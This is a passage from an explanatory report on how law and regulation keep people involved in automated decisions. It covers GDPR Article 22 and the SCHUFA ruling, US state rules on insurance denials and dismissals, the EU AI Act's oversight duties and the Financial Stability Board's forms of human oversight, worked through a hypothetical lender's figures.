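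The EDPS bases its remedies on four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, freedom to override, and suitable intentions. These conditions imply sufficient time, protection from reprisals, training that includes examples of the system failing, and a ban on using the reviewer as a scapegoat. The EDPS also suggests having a second person check important decisions, either after the first or independently. An independent check doubles the labour but should be better against automation bias, because a second reviewer who sees both the system's output and a colleague's agreement has two reasons to accept the output.

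The EDPS suggests a technique from airport security for rare errors. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. A lender could add invented applications with wrong suggestions to its referral queue, which would give underwriters practice and show how many errors they miss. When an institution has too many decisions to review them all, the EDPS accepts checking a sample, but warns that the harm may already have happened and that people outside the sample get no help.

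The EDPS paper also suggests that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, institutions should presume that the system is deciding and design safeguards to match. This is advice on designing oversight, not an interpretation of the law. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. As with the hypothetical lender's underwriters, agreement alone does not show whether the officers had checked the recommendation.

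## When does the law treat a system's output as the decision?

The EDPS advises presuming that a system is making the decision when reviewers rely on it heavily, but this advice is not binding. Legislatures and courts have their own tests, which differ on how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. These tests can determine whether an institution may automate a decision at all and what it must tell the person affected.

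### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known test is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), interpreted this right in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects.

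The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is serious enough. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the court interpreted the word broadly enough that it can include calculating a credit score. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The wording does not limit the article to unfavorable decisions, so an automatic approval that commits someone to a loan contract seems to count too.

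"Solely" is the hardest word to apply, because Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do. Europe's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a company cannot avoid the article by having someone routinely apply the system's output. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

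- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An institution that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights. The GDPR therefore lets a lender remove people from the original decision only if it keeps someone available to reconsider it. A stricter rule, which matters more to health insurers than to most lenders, allows automated decisions to use health data and other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

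The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. The hypothetical lender could have people read all 10,000 monthly applications if it employed 20 underwriters instead of three. It fails the test if "necessary" means that no other method would work, but it probably passes if the word means that automation is a reasonable way to handle the volume.

### The SCHUFA case

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent. It described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. SCHUFA added that it only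 supplied information and its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is already an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In December 2023, the CJEU answered that it is.

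The answer rested on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The CJEU took this finding as given. It reasoned that a score with such a determining role affects the applicant significantly, and that producing the score is therefore a decision in its own right. The bank kept the formal authority to lend or refuse, but the CJEU looked at who had real authority over the outcome. It gave no percentage for "strongly", so a lender that follows low scores 80 per cent of the time can't tell from the judgment whether those scores count as decisions.

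Genicot points out that the court handled its conditions oddly. The main dispute was whether a score is itself a decision or only informs the bank's decision. The court found that "decision" was broad enough to cover a score, and then considered the score's influence on the bank when it discussed how seriously the applicant was affected.

The court also argued that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank decides, SCHUFA does not have to provide that information. The bank may have to, but it generally can't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. OQ could therefore have been unable to get the information from either company. The prohibition and its safeguards would not have applied to the score either, even though the score had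 largely settled her application.

After the ruling, SCHUFA could continue credit scoring only under one of the three exceptions. The obvious candidate was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU left the question to the German court, but held that a national law can't authorise profiling that disregards the GDPR's general principles.

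In February 2024 the German cabinet approved a bill to replace section 31 with rules on creating scores as well as using them. It would have barred scoring companies from using data such as people's names, addresses and social media activity. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early. In response to the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. It later announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which consumers would be able to check for themselves.

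### One score, two legal positions

SCHUFA's comment about its customers shows the main difficulty with the judgment. Suppose two banks receive the same score for the same applicant. One automatically refuses anyone who scores below 90 per cent. The other reads the applicant's bank statements and treats the score as one of ten factors. The bureau has made an automated decision about the first application but apparently not about the second, although it did the same calculation for both.

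Genicot thinks this will be hard to apply, because the GDPR requires a company to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data. The bureau would have to know in advance how each buyer will use the score. Lenders, employers and insurers all buy scores, and any of them can change how they use them. If one buyer adds an automatic cut-off, the bureau may be in breach without knowing it.

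If a bureau asks its customers to promise that a person makes the final decision, those that want to keep buying scores have a strong reason to agree. They may believe the promise is true even if their reviewers approve whatever they see. The bureau can't easily check, because it usually doesn't learn what the reviewer read or how the application ended.

Genicot suggests, as one solution, treating every credit score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone will use them. The comparison supports a general right to an explanation better than it supports extending Article 22, because the American rule only requires disclosure. Article 22 would also prohibit every score that did not fit an exception, including those that barely influence anyone. Lawmakers could avoid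 this by giving people a right to an explanation of any score and applying the prohibition only to scores that settle the outcome.

### Explaining the logic

In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

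The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The hypothetical lender might tell a declined applicant that, with everything else unchanged, another £200 of monthly income would have lifted her score above the cut-off of 580.

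Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they can't decide for themselves that it outweighs the applicant's rights. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the applicant may see. SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a broad outline of its method, which would probably not meet this standard.

An explanation of the score may still leave out part of the decision. When a credit bureau explains why an applicant scored 570, the applicant still needs the lender to explain why it set the cut-off at 580.

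### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would remove the argument that automated decisions are unnecessary for the hypothetical lender because it could hire 17 more underwriters.

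EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments then negotiated the proposal in the Council, where an early compromise text seemed to have dropped the redesign of Article 22, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft in which a recital restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

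The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to a law firm's summary from late November (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026). Until the two institutions agree on a text, the current Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

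### What a person must do to count

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also removed the general prohibition on solely automated decisions, so the classification restricts a British lender less than a German one. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, the British lender can automate it without fitting one of the three EU exceptions, as long as it tells the applicant and lets her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

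California defines the reviewer's job more precisely. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then give notice, answer requests for information and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules will not cover many bank loans, however, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

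In Colorado, by contrast, a new law will apply when a system "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law defines consequential decisions by listing areas such as lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, which had regulated "high-risk" systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

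Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law still covers a system when a human reviews its output. A person can request human review after an adverse outcome, and the reviewer must have the training to review the decision and the authority to override it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output".

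| Law | What a person must do to count | Effect of meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Undefined in the article; official guidance asks for authority, competence and attention to all relevant data | The decision falls outside Article 22 |
| UK | Have meaningful involvement in taking the decision | The decision is not solely automated |
| California | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The technology falls outside the rules |
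| Colorado | Consider primary evidence, with training, authority and information, and not default to the output | The institution has met its duty to review; the system remains covered |

Former Cigna employees alleged that its doctors signed off denials in batches without opening patients' files, which Cigna disputes. A review like that would not satisfy the California or Colorado definition. An underwriter with eight minutes per file is harder to classify, because she might have time to read the bank statements in some files but not in others. None of these laws sets a minimum review time.

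A practical advantage of the Colorado approach is that an institution can't escape the law by having someone nominally review the system's output, so it has less reason to do so. A regulator can also decide whether the law applies without establishing what an underwriter was thinking. The disadvantage is that a lender whose staff study every file has the same duties of notice and explanation as one whose staff barely look.

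The Colorado law also has gaps. Institutions must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly's short official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, omits this qualification. A lender could argue that reviewing thousands of small loans costs too much, although those borrowers are the least likely to have had a human review initially. The law's definition of a consequential decision also excludes activities involving fraud-prevention and anti-money-laundering technology, so someone whose bank wrongly stops a transfer may get no explanation under this law.

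Other provisions address changes that can shift authority to a system unnoticed. Developers must tell the institutions using their systems about updates likely to materially affect the outputs. After an adverse outcome, the person affected can ask for the system's name and version number. If a routine update has changed who gets a loan, those records at least make it possible to find out which version produced the decision. The records must be kept for at least three years.

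### The EU's consumer credit rules

The EU has a second test for consumer loans, under a directive that applies from 20 November 2026. Like Colorado's law, it applies whether or not a person took part. If a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and that they can ask for a human assessment.

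The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not ordinary mortgages. Within that range, the meaning of "solely" matters much less to a rejected applicant, because she doesn't have to prove that the underwriter's review was only a formality. But the directive does not prohibit automated lending, so Article 22 still determines whether the lender could automate the original decision. The EU AI Act's separate duties on human oversight concern how people supervise high-risk systems, not whose decision it was.

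### The hypothetical lender's 10,000 applications

Suppose the hypothetical lender operated under each of these laws in turn, and that no exemption applied to it:

| Law | 5,500 automatic approvals | 3,000 automatic declines | 1,500 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated; need an exception | Solely automated; need an exception | Outside Article 22 if the underwriter really decides |
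| UK | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards | Not solely automated if her involvement is meaningful |
| California | Covered | Covered | Outside the rules if she analyses the output and other relevant information |
| Colorado | Covered; explanation and review only if the terms are materially worse than similar borrowers get | Covered; explanation within 30 days and review on request | Covered; explanation and review if the outcome is adverse |
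| EU consumer credit | Right to human intervention | Right to human intervention | Right to human intervention |

The automatic approvals and declines are fairly easy to classify, because nobody reviews them. The referrals are harder, and the lender's records may not settle how to classify them. Its underwriters overturn 60 of the 1,500 suggestions, so they follow the system 96 per cent of the time. That rate is not directly comparable with SCHUFA's "almost all cases", because the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned refusals that followed low scores rather than overall agreement.

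Suppose the system suggests refusing 600 of the referred applications and approving 900. If all 60 overrides are of suggested refusals, one in ten of those applicants gets a loan. If all are of suggested approvals, every suggested refusal stands. The overall agreement rate is 96 per cent either way, but the second pattern looks much more like SCHUFA.

It is also unclear how far SCHUFA applies to a lender that runs its own model. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker there, because the same company runs the model and makes the final decision, so it can't send the applicant elsewhere for an explanation. But the court also relied on the score's determining role, and a score can have that role whoever calculates it. A careful lender would therefore keep evidence of what its underwriters examined in each file and how often they disagreed with the score.

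The rights to human intervention also add work for the same three underwriters. If one in 20 of the automatically declined applicants asks for a review, the underwriters get 150 more files a month. Without new staff, the average time per file falls from about 17 minutes to 15, even if hearing an applicant's objections takes no longer than an ordinary referral. That would leave less time for the 1,500 referrals, where the lender's legal position depends on how carefully the underwriters work.

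## Which decisions do regulators reserve for people, and which do they push towards automation?

Definitions of a solely automated decision help an institution classify an arrangement it already has, but some laws name an act that only a person may perform. In American health insurance that act is usually the denial, so software can help approve an operation but only a clinician may refuse it. Deadlines, by contrast, push institutions towards automation. A bank that has ten seconds to complete a payment can't ask an analyst to review it, even though no rule requires the bank to use a machine.

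### Medical-necessity denials

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) took effect in January 2025. It governs utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may do so. The clinician has to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

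California already reserved denials for clinicians before SB 1120. Many states had similar rules when Cigna's medical directors were allegedly signing PxDx denials in batches, so requiring a doctor to decide does not ensure that a doctor reads the file. SB 1120 adds requirements for the software, which must use the patient's own clinical information, can't rely solely on group data, and is open to state inspection. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so a California insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna has about PxDx, that its program is not an algorithm.

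A written refusal to the treating doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible, which gives clinicians a reason not to sign refusals in bulk. One Cigna director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. If doctors had phoned her to discuss 1 per cent of them, she would have taken about 30 calls every working day. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. The maximum for requests made before or during treatment is five business days once the insurer has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger.

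Insurance staff without a medical licence may approve a request, but it is less certain whether software may approve one by itself. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the law as requiring a clinician for approvals too. One sentence in the law supports this reading by reserving every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. However, that sentence refers back to the rule about who may deny or modify a request, and other parts of the law mention the software's own "determination". The text seems to fit better with the narrower reading that only an adverse decision needs a clinician, though an insurer that relies on this reading takes some legal risk.

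The ban on delay is harder to apply. If software approves the clear requests in seconds and sends the rest to a doctor, those requests take longer. A regulator would presumably accept an ordinary wait for a doctor but object to a queue that doctors rarely get to.

Other states set different limits. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial, so a doctor can still rely on it heavily. Texas forbids an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Since July 2026 Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement. California also limits the use of AI in treatment itself. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

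Denial rates are a poor way to tell whether SB 1120 works. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) put the share of claims California insurers denied in the year before the law at about a quarter. Many of those denials would have been unrelated to medical necessity, since insurers also reject claims for missing paperwork or for services a policy excludes. The rate could also stay the same while doctors took over decisions that software used to make, or fall for unrelated reasons. Better evidence would be how long clinicians spend on each denial and how often outside reviewers overturn denials. The state regulator must check each insurer's compliance in periodic surveys, but the law does not require it to measure review times.

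### Medicare Advantage and individual circumstances

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, in force since January 2024, require plans to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes when making coverage decisions. Whiteford Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* notes that a physician or similar professional must also review adverse decisions on medical necessity. As in California, approvals do not require this review.

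The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told insurers in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but can't end the care on that prediction alone. Someone must reassess the patient's condition before the plan issues a notice of termination. A plan also can't use AI alone to refuse a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay.

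The main weakness of a forecast such as nH Predict's 16.6 days is that the software makes it before anyone knows how the patient will recover. The reassessment rule addresses this because a reviewer on day 16 can find out whether she can climb her own stairs. Under the rule, plans can still use the forecast to schedule the reassessment, as UnitedHealth says its coordinators do.

CMS also requires a plan to publish any coverage criteria of its own and bars it from using AI to shift them over time. A model that retrains itself on last year's denials could become stricter without anyone deciding that it should, which would put the plan in breach. If a patient makes a fast-track appeal against the end of care, the plan must prove that stopping it was correct.

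### Dismissal and discipline

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that this reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

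The choice between those two kinds of evidence could matter a great deal. Suppose a warehouse system flags a packer for scanning too few parcels. A manager who opens the scanning data will find that he did, which corroborates the output but adds no new information. A manager who speaks to the packer's supervisor may learn that he spent the week training new staff, which the system's data did not show. Both managers seem to satisfy the wording, unless the first should have realised that the data were misleading.

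The law doesn't define "primarily", but once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it met the duties of review and notice. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and independent contractors as well as employees. HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even the most innocuous tools. Legislators also narrowed the 2026 bill. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) describes a June version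 that still covered "deactivation", which for a delivery driver means losing access to the app that provides the work. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators later removed that term and replaced "worker" with "employee". The law therefore does not protect contractors, whom software often manages most closely.

Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law does not yet apply, so neither side has results to support its position.

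### Approvals in Thai and Malaysian banking

The Bank of Thailand's 2025 AI policy calls for human participation or human oversight when banks use AI to approve credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals or transfers, according to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026). This wording leaves banks considerable room, because participation suggests a person in the loop, while oversight could mean only a person on the loop.

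Sources also disagree about whether the policy is binding. Kang treats it as a requirement, but the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls the document voluntary and says it "encourages" financial firms to adopt its practices. The difference may be small in practice, since a bank has good reason to follow advice from the authority that inspects it. Even so, it would be wrong to cite Thailand as having banned automated lending.

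Kang applies the policy to banks that use AI agents to write software. In his framework, a person must approve any change to the credit approval cut-off before the agent writes the code and again before the bank starts using it. A person therefore controls the rule, but nobody has to look at the applicants it affects. Kang estimates, from assumed figures rather than any bank's experience, that his framework would preserve 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of unsupervised coding agents.

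Malaysian rules require the customer to take an explicit action for every transfer of funds, according to *Banking Done Right* (2025), which describes a Malaysian bank's AI assistant. A single confirmation is enough for small sums. Above RM250, the customer must also pass a second check, such as a fingerprint or password. The assistant can prepare a payment from a spoken request, but it can't send the money by itself.

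| Rule | Act that needs a person | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary | Hold a relevant licence and consider the doctor's recommendation, the history and the circumstances |
| Medicare Advantage | Refusing care as medically unnecessary, including ending it early | Assess the individual patient against permitted coverage criteria |
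| California SB 947 | Disciplining or dismissing an employee | Corroborate the output if the employer primarily relied on it |
| Bank of Thailand policy | Approving credit, accounts, deposits, withdrawals or transfers | Take part in the decision or oversee the system |
| Malaysian payment rules | Sending money from an account | Confirm as the customer, with a second check above RM250 |

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

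The EU AI Act leaves most decisions open to automation but requires that a person be able to intervene. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In credit, these are systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect fraud. In insurance, they are systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health policies. The high-risk list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or claims handling, so a private health insurer's system for denying claims could fall outside the category that covers its system for setting premiums.

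The Act covers systems that authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. A system like Michigan's MiDAS would fit that description but might not count as AI, because MiDAS ran on fixed if-then rules. According to a recital, the Act should not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

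Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

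Neither article requires a person to review every case. The hypothetical lender could leave its 8,500 automatic decisions in place if a trained manager were able to reverse any of them and shut the model off, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict those decisions. The Act comes closest to reserving a decision for people in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

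These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit, insurance and benefits, so there is no record of compliance to assess. The Act also generally exempts a system already on the market at the start date until its design changes significantly. A lender that installs a model before that date and does not change its design significantly could avoid both articles for years, which gives it a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply eventually even if nobody changes them.

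### How a deadline can settle the question

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation pushes banks to automate decisions about suspicious payments, although it does not explicitly require automation. It requires instant euro transfers to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any time of day, every day. Banks in the euro area have had to receive such payments since January 2025 and to send them since October 2025. An analyst needs longer than ten seconds to open an alert, so software must decide whether to release or refuse a suspicious payment.

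The bank in the earlier example checks 20 million payments a month and refers one in a thousand to an analyst. If every payment became instant, the bank would have to settle those 20,000 referrals automatically. If 1,000 of them were fraudulent, refusing them all would block 19,000 genuine payments, and releasing them all would let 1,000 thefts through. The bank could choose a point in between by moving the cut-off, but it couldn't get the information that phoning the customer would provide.

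The regulation does move some checks outside the ten seconds. Banks compare their customers with EU sanctions lists at least once a day, instead of screening both parties again during each instant transfer. This gives a person time to investigate a possible match before any payment is waiting. The payer's bank must also check that the recipient's name matches the account number, and warn the payer of a mismatch before she authorises the transfer. She then decides whether to continue.

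Since October 2024, by contrast, British law has allowed banks to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives someone time to telephone the customer, but some genuine payments arrive late.

Longer deadlines still affect staffing. Since January 2026, a federal rule in the United States has given Medicare Advantage plans seven calendar days to answer an ordinary request for prior authorisation, half the previous limit, and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. The rule also applies to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. A doctor can easily review a request in seven days, but the insurer needs enough doctors to keep its backlog below seven days' work, even in busy periods.

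If an insurer's reviewers can handle 1,100 requests a day and a winter surge brings in 1,500, the backlog grows by 400 a day. Under the old 14-day limit, the backlog can reach 15,400 requests before decisions are late, which takes about 38 days. Under the new seven-day limit, it can reach only 7,700, which takes about 19 days. The insurer could have handled a month-long surge under the old limit without new staff or software. Under the new one, it has to hire reviewers, stop requiring authorisation for some treatments, or let an automated system decide some of the requests.

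Because only a clinician can refuse a request, an insurer can most safely automate the requests it expects to approve. Combining this rule with a deadline therefore favours automatic approval, even if neither rule mentions it. Patients benefit as long as the remaining doctors have time to read the requests that software doesn't approve.

An insurer's incentives also depend on what happens when it misses the deadline. In Medicare Advantage, a missed deadline counts as a refusal, so a slow insurer keeps its money unless the patient appeals. Michigan's law on prior authorisation treats an unanswered request as granted, which gives insurers there a much stronger reason to answer on time, and perhaps to let software issue the answer.

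### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 CMS began a six-state pilot that extends prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

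Here CMS, a public agency, is directly promoting AI-assisted review, which creates decisions that nobody previously had to make. It keeps the one-sided safeguard, under which software can support an approval but a licensed clinician must make any decision that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria.

The companies have a financial incentive that works against that safeguard, because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. The clinician still decides, but she works for a company that can earn more when she refuses a request. If the company's share were 10 per cent and a procedure cost $8,000, a refusal that stood would earn the company $800. If a clinician's review cost $100, the company would profit on average from sending a request for review whenever the chance of a lasting refusal was above one in eight.

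Savings alone won't show whether the pilot succeeds, because Medicare spends less whenever a reviewer prevents an operation, whether or not it would have helped the patient. To find out whether the refused operations would have helped, evaluators would have to follow patients after a refusal and compare them with similar patients in states outside the pilot.

### Systems that may approve but not deny

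One-sided rules make most sense when the institution already guards against wrongful approvals. A health insurer loses money when it pays for unnecessary care, so it has good reason to look for such cases. Patients wrongly denied care may be ill or may not understand the letter, and they often don't appeal. Requiring a clinician for denials adds a check on the errors the insurer has the least incentive to catch.

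The rule also makes refusing more expensive. If the hypothetical lender needed an underwriter for every decline, its 3,000 automatic declines would join the 1,500 referrals. At 17 minutes each, the extra reviews would cost about £34,000 a month, and the lender would need nine underwriters instead of three. It might then approve some borderline applications because reviewing a refusal would cost more than the expected loss. An insurer might likewise pay small claims when a doctor's review would cost more than the claim. If the lender hired nobody, its three underwriters would have under six minutes for each file and would sign off declines without adding much judgement.

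Reviewers under a one-sided rule also see only the cases that the system did not approve. A doctor who reviews such files all day may come to expect a reason for refusal in each one. An insurer could test for this by mixing in files that its system would have approved, without telling the doctor which ones they are.

The case for one-sided rules weakens when a wrongful approval hurts the person who receives it. Someone who gets a loan she can't repay may lose her car and damage her credit record. A customer whose bank approves a transfer to a fraudster may never recover the money. An authority that overpays benefits may demand the money back years later. Authorities in Michigan and Australia made such demands even of claimants who had not been overpaid. Unnecessary surgery can cause complications. In each case the person gets what she asked for, so she has no reason to complain until the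 damage appears.

The Bank of Thailand's list of approvals addresses these harms better than California's list of denials does, but it would be expensive for a bank that interpreted it strictly. If underwriters had to confirm all 5,500 of a lender's automatic approvals as well as decide the referrals, the lender would need 14 underwriters, and most would spend their days confirming loans that were never in doubt.

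A cheaper protection is to regulate loan approvals without requiring a person to make them. The EU's new consumer credit directive lets a lender grant a loan only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the repayments. Software can make that assessment, but the applicant has a right to human intervention. A supervisor could check the results by sampling approved loans and counting how many should have been refused, given what the borrowers could afford when they applied.

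## Can an accountable manager take the place of case-by-case review?

If software approves a loan without an employee looking at it, a regulator will still want someone at the lender to answer for the result. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84 per cent of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) considered it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a person in the loop. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its recommendations are not binding, but bank regulators help to write them.

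### Authority over the system

A reviewer can correct individual cases but usually can't change the system that produces them. Suppose a faulty data feed affects 200 of the hypothetical lender's 10,000 monthly applicants, spread evenly across the pipeline. About 30 of them reach an underwriter. Even if she catches the error in all 30 cases, the other 170 applicants get an outcome based on wrong data, and the same thing happens next month. A manager who can fix the feed, move the cut-off or drop the supplier can stop the error for all 200.

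Case-by-case review is harder still with AI agents. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* describes the FSB's concern that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal, with a chance of error at each, before staff can intervene. An agent that takes 200 steps per task and gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time will make at least one error in about 18 per cent of its tasks. But if a person had to approve every step, the institution would gain little from using the agent.

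The concern comes from the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published on 10 June. It lists six common forms of human oversight, and an institution can combine them:

| Form of oversight | What people do | Which cases they see |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | All of them |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Those they check or the system flags |
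| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps monitor performance | Those behind an alert |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | Possibly none |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | Possibly none |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against its outputs | Those that people appeal |

"Human-in-command" is the form closest to the accountable manager. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft favours it for agents because reviewing decisions one by one does not scale. The magazine also describes a case study in which people approve every rule before deployment, and calls this the most hands-on of the six forms. This gives people close control of the rules, but a single approved rule can settle thousands of cases within days without anyone reading them.

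### Answering for cases nobody has read

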